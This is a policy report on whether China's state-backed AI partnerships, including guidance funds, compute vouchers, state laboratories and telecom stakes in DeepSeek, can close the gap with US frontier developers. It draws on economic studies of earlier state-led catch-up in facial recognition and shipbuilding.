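# State-backed AI partnerships in China and whether a latecomer can catch up with the United States

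## The question and the terms it needs

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in the United States, and companies in China are some months behind. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend far more than their rivals, and nearly all of the money is private. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI spend less and get more help from the state. In this report, the frontier leader is the country whose developers have the most capable systems at a given date, currently the United States. A latecomer, or follower, is a country trying to reach a frontier that another country has already set, in this case China.

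Informed people disagree about whether the latecomer can still catch up. One side holds that a lead becomes permanent once AI systems can build their own successors, because the leading country's machines are then the best AI researchers and each generation speeds up the next. The other side holds that leads tend to shrink because followers can read the leaders' papers, copy their products and avoid their failed approaches. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a modelling study from the American research organisation RAND, describes much the same two camps and criticises both for relying on intuition without a shared framework for testing it. Some participants in the debate also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then into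 a durable lead, and it asks Washington to protect that advantage.

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at lower cost, and that August Beijing launched AI Plus, a programme to spread the use of AI through the economy. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In early December 2026 the state-owned operator China Telecom released a model trained entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips, the state-run Global Times reported in *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*.

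### What a state can supply

This report uses "public-private partnership" broadly, to mean any arrangement in which a state supplies money, computing power, data, purchase orders or staff and companies do much of the work, with or without a formal contract. In China the support usually takes one of five forms, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of Chinese AI policy, has examples of each.

The most direct form is equity. The state buys shares in companies in favoured industries, often through government guidance funds, which invest state capital, frequently alongside private capital. RAND's survey mentions an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. The state also subsidises computing through vouchers that lower a company's bill for data-centre time, and through a national network that is to pool machines in public and private data centres. Public laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Lab, do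 research and train people. In procurement, public bodies become customers, as when local governments buy drones and smart-city systems. The last form is data access. Local governments run open data platforms, and in October 2026 Beijing founded National Data Group, a state-owned company that is to pool data across industries and regions. How companies will access the data has not yet been disclosed, according to a Russian-language news report, *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026).

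How much state backing can help a latecomer catch up depends on how developers build frontier models. A developer starts with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and trains it in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, it practises particular tasks, such as writing code that passes a test, and the developer reinforces whatever worked.

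Both stages involve a great deal of trial and error, because nobody knows in advance which design or training recipe will work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the labour roughly in two. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments from crashing, look for bugs and assemble datasets.

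Training and running AI models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A developer uses its compute to serve customers, make models more capable and make them safer. These uses compete for the same chips, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of possible AI treaties, bases its model on that competition.

A state can pay for power stations, salaries, data centres and datasets, but most of these are things China already has or things that do little without advanced chips, which it is short of. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. As for data, laboratories in both countries pre-train on largely the same internet, of which about 1.1% is in Chinese. The gains increasingly come from post-training,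 which needs specialised material that raw government records do not easily provide. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Money can attract some researchers, though salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of American ones, and researchers also want chips to experiment with.

State money helps China least with chips, because export controls keep it from buying the best ones at any price. These controls are US and allied rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, published in Global Times, reports that Washington has recently extended them to some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Global Times, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax gave his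 company's newest model, M4, 50 marks out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. He also said that a redesign had made the system 55 times as efficient in two months. A central disagreement about whether China can catch up is whether such improvements can make up for a lack of chips. Anthropic thinks they cannot, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which themselves require compute.

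A follower can also progress by learning from the leader. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from leader to follower by any route. One easy route is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* notes that laboratories everywhere do some of it. But American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing it on a huge scale without permission. Beijing calls the accusations baseless.

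### Three measures of being behind

Press reports use percentages and months interchangeably to describe China's position. Gan distinguishes three quantities. The capability gap is how far the follower's models trail the leader's at a given date, on a scale of what the models can do. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped now.

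Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 points and the follower's scores 94, and both improve by 1 point a month. The capability gap is 6 points, and the calendar lag is six months, because the leader was at 94 six months ago. If the leader halted, the follower would catch up in six months if it made all its progress through its own research. But if it made only 0.2 points a month that way and picked up the other 0.8 from the leader, catching up would take longer, because the follower would have less left to learn from the leader as the gap narrowed.

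In Gan's simplest version, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. The catch-up time is ln(1 + u) / δ, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Here δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and u is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so catching up takes about 12 months, twice the calendar lag.

If AI progress speeds up in both countries to 3 points a month and the follower still passes each level six months after the leader, the effect on the catch-up time depends on where the follower's extra speed comes from.

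| Situation | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 1 point a month | 6 points | 6 months | about 12 months |
| Both gain 3 points a month; the follower's own research has tripled | 18 points | 6 months | about 12 months |
| Both gain 3 points a month; the follower's own research has not changed | 18 points | 6 months | about 17 months |

The gap has tripled while the lag has stayed the same. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares the same effect between rich and poor economies to the Tour de France, where the distance between riders grows when they reach a downhill stretch but the time between them doesn't change. The catch-up time can also change while the gap stays the same. In a scenario Gan simulates, both countries pause and the gap freezes, but computing power keeps growing, so the time a cheating follower would need to catch up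 falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years.

This is why two headlines that seem to conflict can both be right. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a capability gap on a single test, where the best Chinese model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives an estimated calendar lag of about six months. Neither figure is a catch-up time, which a government would want to know before letting its own companies slow down.

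### Three meanings of catching up

In its narrowest sense, catching up means producing a Chinese model that performs as well as the best American one, and most tests and headlines concern this sense. A broader sense is matching the United States in economic or military use of AI. Here, "adoption" means the spread of AI use through an economy, as distinct from the diffusion of knowledge between countries.

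A country can lead in either model capability or adoption without leading in the other. Anthropic regards model capability as the most important front of the competition, yet concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Beijing's goals lean toward adoption. RAND found that Chinese policy discussion concentrates on industrial applications and much less on a race to human-level AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and official policy.

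Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects the opposite problem. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take decades to spread through economies and armies, and that China is weak at spreading them. Its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. Even if China's models were as good as America's, it might therefore still lag in using them. Ding grants that self-improving AI could break the historical pattern, but he doubts it will, because organisations would still have to change how they work to use the new tools.

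Overtaking is harder than either kind of matching. A follower that draws level has nobody left to copy, so it can then advance only as fast as its own research allows. Gan shows that a leader who keeps advancing at least that fast never loses first place. In his illustrative calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace when both are at the same capability. That figure comes from assumed inputs and is not a measurement of China. But the argument doesn't depend on it, and it implies that years of steadily closing the gap are weak evidence that a follower will overtake the leader.

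### The argument that it will be too late

The claim that the chance disappears once AI does AI research is really four claims, and the argument needs all of them.

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of designing, testing and training new AI systems. This is automated AI research.
2. Automation accelerates AI progress. In the strongest version AI-made software improvements feed on one another without any more chips, which is a software intelligence explosion.
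3. The gain stays with the leader, because the follower can neither copy it nor produce its own in time.
4. The lead in AI becomes lasting economic or military power.

Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole argument about 24%.

Different evidence bears on each. For automation, the relevant evidence is tests of AI systems on research tasks and records of how AI companies use their own models. Evidence of use has existed for some time. At a July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

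Heavy use of AI in research does not establish that research is accelerating. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast but get no faster after that. Further acceleration depends on whether such bottlenecks last. The evidence on this consists of measurements of the pace of algorithmic progress and theory about how much research output extra effort produces. It may not settle much in advance. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can each fit observations that seem to contradict them into their own view, because they can disagree about whether the same thing is a bottleneck or a source of future growth.

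Whether the leader keeps its gain depends on diffusion, so the most relevant evidence is cases of copying and the history of the lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. A leader that kept its best models for internal research would give the follower less to learn from. But the follower may also automate its research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The follower would then need the compute to run its automated researchers.

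The argument that better AI leads to lasting power draws on economic models and on studies of how earlier technologies spread. It also depends on how well a system that excels at AI research performs in factories, laboratories and armies, where some of the workshop's participants expected slow learning from real-world trials. Sytsma calls this lasting power a decisive economic advantage, a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore balance in any relevant time. In his model, a leader can gain this advantage without automated research. Wide use of AI can yield data that improves the models, and profits can pay for more data centres, which widen the lead further. In his simulations, a follower that acts can delay or avoid this kind of dominance, but it has little leverage over an intelligence explosion already under way.

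## What plans, funds and contracts show about China's AI partnerships

### Plans and targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, with interim goals of keeping pace with the leading countries by 2020 and making major breakthroughs by 2025. That November the science ministry chose four companies and assigned each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. The press soon called them the "national team". SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. Each company was to run an open platform on which other firms could build. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, three of today's best-known developers, were founded later.

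The later plans set more numerical targets but still leave most of the work to others. AI Plus, from August 2025, sets a target of 70% AI integration in six areas of the economy and government by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy. In January 2026, the industry ministry and eight other agencies issued a follow-up plan for manufacturing, which calls for a thousand industrial AI agents and five hundred demonstration projects by 2027. The essay advises reading such figures as signals of Beijing's priorities, since local officials work out the details.

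Official progress figures are hard to compare with these targets. In December 2026 an industry ministry official said that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, but adoption by a firm may not be the same as "integration" in a sector. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), which reported the remark, put the industry's size at about $180 billion. RAND noted that Beijing had wanted a $100 billion industry by 2030, so China is years ahead of schedule on that measure, though an industry could reach that size without making the best models.

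The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) collects expert comments on the plan. In it, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that government bodies are to buy and lease computing services, build national datasets and share the risk of investments. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes that the plan gives companies a greater role, and that leading firms are to have more freedom over technical routes, partners and spending when they work on state projects. He also calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Details of who pays and on what terms are found in the individual funds and contracts.

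### How fund money reaches a company

Much of the state's equity investment passes through government guidance funds. Wang traces this money in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, drawing partly on interviews with Chinese investors. Beijing first names a sector as strategic, in a five-year plan or the published record of a leadership meeting. Central ministries then put capital into a national fund, whose managers seldom buy shares in start-ups themselves. In the national venture fund launched in 2025 with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), the central fund company invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private venture capitalists. The venture capitalists pick the companies, though state investors often attach strong conditions and sometimes veto a choice or make it themselves.

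In exchange for investment, the company gives up shares and usually takes on other obligations. Local officials commonly require it to bring some of the capital back to their area. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target for its listing date, valuation or revenue. In about two thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Founders who cannot pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

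These terms make the state much less willing to wait for returns. A guidance fund may nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Wang finds that by the time the money reaches a company, the investors want returns in three to five years. That schedule suits a firm adapting existing models for factories better than one doing uncertain frontier research.

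The best-known total for these funds is 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024, across 2,178 funds in all industries, including infrastructure. It counts the capital committed to each fund, as registered, which investors may not have paid in yet. Excluding infrastructure funds, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, about 62% of what the remaining funds set out to raise. Wang gives no total for the money companies received. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, and economists have estimated state funds' investment in AI firms at $184 billion.

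The fund dedicated to AI is much smaller. The finance and industry ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for early-stage companies in fields from computing to robotics. Part of that money came from the third phase of the "Big Fund", a 344 billion yuan pool for the chip industry, so adding the two together counts some money twice. Provinces that want a share of national money usually have to add their own, according to American Affairs.

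### Subsidised computing

A start-up that has raised money still has to rent chips, and many cities pay part of the bill. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, encouraged local governments to issue computing vouchers in December 2023. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. American Affairs gives the terms in four cities:

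| City | Share of the computing bill the city pays |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% for Chinese-made computing, 30% for foreign |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | up to 60% |
| Shanghai | 80% of training fees |

In return for computing vouchers, governments mostly want influence over where and how companies compute. Cities hope generous vouchers will draw AI firms to their own data centres, and Beijing's higher rate for Chinese chips encourages users to choose them. Even Hangzhou's largest voucher would cover only part of the cost of a frontier training run.

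Inland provinces subsidise the companies that supply computing power. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered cloud companies up to half off their power bills, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China. These provinces are part of a national scheme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. Since 2022 the planning agency has been developing eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters so that companies on the crowded coast can send work to places with cheap land and electricity. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with no significant AI research, now has more than fifty data centres. *American Affairs* puts their combined AI capacity at roughly 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a quarter of what the American company xAI has at one site in Memphis.

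Beijing wants to expand this network greatly, but it is not settled who will pay. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft under which the state would finance most of a five-year programme with government bonds and state funds. State telecom companies would operate most of the data centres, and at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese. In July, the planning agency publicly estimated spending of 4 trillion yuan, or about $589 billion, for 2026 to 2030. Its spokesperson said that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The $295 billion figure leaves out private firms such as Alibaba, so the two figures probably overlap. The 4 trillion yuan estimate covers spending by everyone, and much of it should not count as state support.

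In 2025 Beijing told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI processors, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV Profit's *China Readying $295-Billion Blueprint To Power National AI Grid*. This guarantees orders for Huawei and its domestic competitors, but model developers may find the subsidised machines harder to work with than Nvidia's. RAND describes a trade-off between getting better models soon and becoming less vulnerable to sanctions later, and the chip rule favours the second.

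### Laboratories, telecom companies and data

Public laboratories place fewer demands on the companies they work with. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017, and provincial and city governments help fund Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The Beijing Academy of AI has built its own models and releases large open datasets.

Knowledge passes between these institutions and companies in both directions. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, while a team at Shanghai AI Lab built a model for controlling robots from one of Alibaba's open models. Murphy thinks too little knowledge still passes from laboratories to companies. State universities and institutes produce a larger share of breakthroughs in China than in the United States, but the Chinese researchers have little contact with the firms that could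 use their work.

State-owned companies are a newer kind of partner. In February 2026, companies owned by the central government formed a consortium with private firms, universities and research institutes to work on embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. It is therefore not a joint project to build a frontier language model. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) lists the consortium's five priorities, including finding valuable uses, building datasets and linking industry with finance, but mentions no budget.

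The same state-owned enterprises support an open platform called Huanxin. China Mobile, the largest state telecom company, leads the project, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025). Huanxin gives the public free use of 2,200 Chinese-made AI chips, which is useful for students and small firms, but China Telecom needed nearly four times as many for its one Huawei-trained model.

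The telecom companies are now involved in almost every part of the system. They buy Huawei's chips, train models on them, hold shares in DeepSeek and would run most of the planned national data centres. When a state-owned company pays for such things from its own revenue, the cost need not appear in any subsidy budget, which is one reason totals for Chinese state support are so uncertain.

The National Data Group extends the arrangement to data. It is the 100th enterprise under direct central administration, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. The National Data Administration has made the rules for data since 2023, and the new company is to collect and process data and sell access to it. State telecom and power companies are backing it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital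 economy*. Several provinces already have their own data companies. Shanghai's has a registered capital of 5 billion yuan and Fujian's has 10 billion, according to 최's *中 데이터 개발 전담 중앙 국유기업 출범, AI 산업 육성 가속*.

The group has a real problem to solve. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in 2025 that China's good data was fragmented and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. Luong adds that data-security law makes it hard for the owners of large apps to share personal data with other developers. Pooled traffic records would probably help a maker of self-driving cars more than a developer of language models.

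### DeepSeek, before and after state money

DeepSeek had no known state shareholder when it built the models that made it famous. It turned down outside investors and funded itself with profits from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2026, more than a year after releasing its R1 model, DeepSeek changed course on outside investment to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

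DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, a price that implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. The evidence for the state's role in the round comes from press reports. According to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only the National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. This account came from Reuters, which could not verify the details, and DeepSeek did not comment.

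The evidence for the second round is better. In November 2026 China's company registry listed China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity of the state-backed broker CITIC Securities among the members of the partnership that invested in DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts China Mobile's contribution at about 7.7% of the partnership, which owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile's indirect stake is therefore only about 1.3%, worth some 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) at the valuation Yicai gives. Tencent, a private internet company, put in more than China Mobile did.

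No public contract sets out what DeepSeek owes the state in return. Its V4 model runs on Huawei chips, which fits Beijing's wishes, but The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) dates that model to April 2026, before the company's first funding round closed. Ownership records cannot show whether DeepSeek has used Hangzhou's vouchers or any other local subsidy. They do show that the known state investors came in after DeepSeek had reached the front rank, when it needed more money for computing.

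### The cost of letting provinces compete

Beijing decides which sectors to favour, and provinces and cities compete to develop them. This competition gives officials a reason to copy one another and to act quickly, since visible results in a favoured sector help their careers. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping complained that officials everywhere were proposing AI, computing and electric cars, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

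Data centres are the clearest case. Wang counts more than 500 proposed projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western regions that the national scheme was meant to favour. Many finished centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Luong gives the same utilisation range for Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. American Affairs reports that demand in Guizhou's main data-centre zone rose more than fivefold in the year to early 2025, though the zone could still have spare capacity after that growth.

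The waste extends to chips. Many state-owned enterprises and government agencies run their own machines instead of renting from large cloud companies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, says this leaves small, scattered data centres competing for a limited supply of AI chips and using them less efficiently. RAND also singles out AI chip allocation as a wasteful part of Chinese policy. The new five-year plan is meant to correct this by sending work to underused centres, moving organisations onto public clouds and taking back some control over where new centres go.

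Wang argues that the system succeeds partly through its waste. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical, and the price war among their makers cut the cost of using a model by more than 90%, which hurt investors but helped adoption. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because China can replace money lost on a failed start-up more easily than it can replace advanced chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot can't train on modern chips that are sitting in half-empty local data centres.

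### Private firms and the central plan

This evidence weighs against the idea that China has a single state programme to overtake the United States. The leading Chinese developers Luong lists are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. None is a state-owned enterprise or a government laboratory. RAND credits private technology firms with most of the industry's growth, and American Affairs concludes that Beijing has not yet settled on one route to advanced AI. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, quotes the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

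But these private firms can't ignore the state, and they don't raise money in an ordinary private market. In 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money that Chinese venture funds received from their investors. Beijing had helped to create that dependence. Rules from 2018 cut off a large domestic source of private funding, and a campaign against technology companies began in 2021 with a fine of 18.2 billion yuan for Alibaba. Foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023 as relations with Washington worsened. Some of today's state money therefore replaces private funding lost because of government policy, and can't simply be counted as extra.

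The documents support a moderate view of the partnerships. State help has made it easier to start AI companies, keep them supplied with electricity and find them customers. At the frontier, private developers did the decisive work, and in the best-documented case, the state invested afterwards. The documents don't show how many of those developers would have reached the frontier without heavily state-financed venture funds or researchers trained at state universities.

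### New limits on exporting AI

Beijing has generally encouraged companies to publish their models. Hangzhou pays a developer 1 million yuan for making a model open source, and several national plans support open development. But rules the government proposed on 16 October 2026 would work against this by adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The rules would cover any company with the listed technology, whether or not it has taken state money.

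The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, and a model that meets any one of them would need a licence. The first is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, about five times the estimate for the largest Chinese training runs so far. The second is two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached by October. The third is a place in the global top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which the model must also have been trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

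The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would stay free of controls, and new open-source releases could get automatic licences. But a company would have to involve the ministry before publishing a powerful model. The requirement to register exports is already in force, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), the controls were still a proposal on 3 December.

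Developers have become more careful since the announcement. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect these steps with the draft, which would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. If closed releases become normal, Chinese developers will learn less from one another's models, which would make catching up harder.

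### Partnerships in the United States

The US government also works with AI companies, but it has no equivalent of the Chinese system, in which cities help carry out national plans by issuing computing vouchers. American Affairs points out that the United States has no national computing vouchers for start-ups, no target for AI use across the economy and no regular way to get states to compete over federal priorities. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to DigiChina, thinks the main difference is the role of the state. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 relies mostly on removing obstacles for private companies.

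The US federal government mainly contributes research facilities and contracts. The executive order that created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, but the work depends on funding from Congress. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes for military and office use. Even the maximum is small for companies of this size.

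State ownership is rarer in the United States than in China. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money from grants and a defence programme that it had already awarded to the company. Intel's announcement describes the stake as passive, with no seat on the board. Stargate, the largest American data-centre project of that year, is mainly private, although it was launched at the White House. OpenAI's announcement describes plans to spend $500 billion over four years and lists the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investor backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

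## What studies of earlier state-led catch-up found

Records of funds and contracts show where state money went, but measuring what it achieved also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Economists have tried to estimate this for several state-backed industries, including Chinese AI.

### Police data and facial recognition

The best evidence that a Chinese public-private partnership made AI companies more productive comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted the software each firm had registered with the industry ministry, since Chinese firms must register new products and major upgrades.

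The researchers compared firms that had all won a contract from a public security agency, such as a city police department. Comparing them with firms that hadn't won contracts would have been misleading, because the winners were older and richer to begin with. Some of the agencies were in areas with many high-resolution street cameras per resident, and others were in areas with few. Firms working for agencies in areas with many cameras probably got far more footage of faces to train on. If the two kinds of contract were otherwise alike, any extra software these firms produced was due to the data.

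Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones, an increase of 20.2% on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%, so work for the police didn't crowd out commercial work. Firms with data-poor contracts also grew, registering about 5.8 more commercial products over the same period after adjusting for industry-wide trends. The extra data therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the commercial growth that followed a data-rich contract. The rest is harder to interpret, since firms that win contracts may have been about to grow anyway.

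The firms that won data-rich contracts were still somewhat stronger than the others, with average capital of $35 million compared with $20 million. But Beraja and colleagues found no difference in the two groups' output trends before the contracts, and the result held when they controlled for the firms' age, capital and earlier software. However, their measures were somewhat indirect. They inferred access to data from the number of cameras and counted products without testing how well the products worked.

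The study also compares Chinese firms only with one another, so it can't show whether police data brought China closer to the world's best facial recognition. It is unclear whether the result applies to language models, because Chinese and American laboratories train those on largely the same internet text, whereas the police have footage of faces that no private company could collect.

### State venture capital in AI

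The $184 billion estimate of state investment in AI firms comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The paper traced 1,863 government funds through as many as four layers of intermediate funds and found investments in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million per firm. It identified AI firms by keywords in their registration records, such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data", so much of the money could have gone to companies far from frontier model development.

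State funds backed companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as the average state-backed firm. By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms had increased their software output by around 500%. Their output grew faster than that of the privately backed firms, but from a much lower base, and the privately backed firms still had more software in total.

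Private investors often followed the state into AI companies. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both state and private money, the researchers compared the dates of the first investments for those founded after 2010. The state had invested first in about 71% of them. DeepSeek, which became famous without any known state shareholder, is an exception. Private investors were more likely to follow when a state fund had invested in a company directly than when state money had come through another fund. The difference was largest for companies with little software of their own. The researchers suggest that private investors treat a direct state investment as a sign that a company suits the government's plans, which is valuable information in China.

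The order of events doesn't prove that state money attracted private money. State funds may invest at an earlier stage, or may be good at finding companies that private investors would have found a year later. The commercial databases behind the study also tend to over-represent prominent and successful deals. Beraja and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending. The study has no comparison group to show what these firms would have achieved without state funds. It measures output by registered software, which is a weak indicator of the quality of a frontier model.

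### Ships: a large market share at a high price

China made less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. It declared shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010, and within a few years it overtook the leaders, Japan and South Korea. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimated how much of this rise was due to subsidies and what the subsidies cost.

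China did not publish the subsidies, so the economists had to infer them. Using data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014, they built a model in which yards decide whether to open, how much to build, how much to invest and when to close. They estimated the costs that would explain the yards' behaviour before and after the policy began, and treated the drop in Chinese costs as the subsidy. Then they simulated the world industry without the subsidies. This simulation is their comparison group, so the results depend on how well the model describes real shipyards.

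China's shipbuilding subsidies came to an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). They raised the country's share of the world market from 29% to 42%, and 70% of that expansion was taken from Japanese and South Korean yards. The subsidies were a poor investment, because each yuan added only 0.18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders.

Much of the waste came from how the state gave out the money. More than two thirds went to help new yards open, for example through cheap land, and this attracted small, inefficient firms. About 90% was spent in the boom years of 2006 to 2008, when yards were near full capacity and expansion was most expensive. In 2013 the government began to favour a "White List" of approved yards, which improved returns. But only 31 of the 56 listed yards that the economists could study would have qualified if the government had chosen yards by expected profits,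 and the list leaned toward state-owned firms. In the model, subsidies worked best when they went to efficient yards for three to five years and then stopped.

Profit may not have been the government's main aim. The larger fleet reduced shipping costs, which the economists roughly estimate increased China's trade by $144 billion a year. Yards that built both merchant and naval ships also increased their output of each. *Industrial Policy*, a related paper by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea had run national shipbuilding programmes before China, with mixed success.

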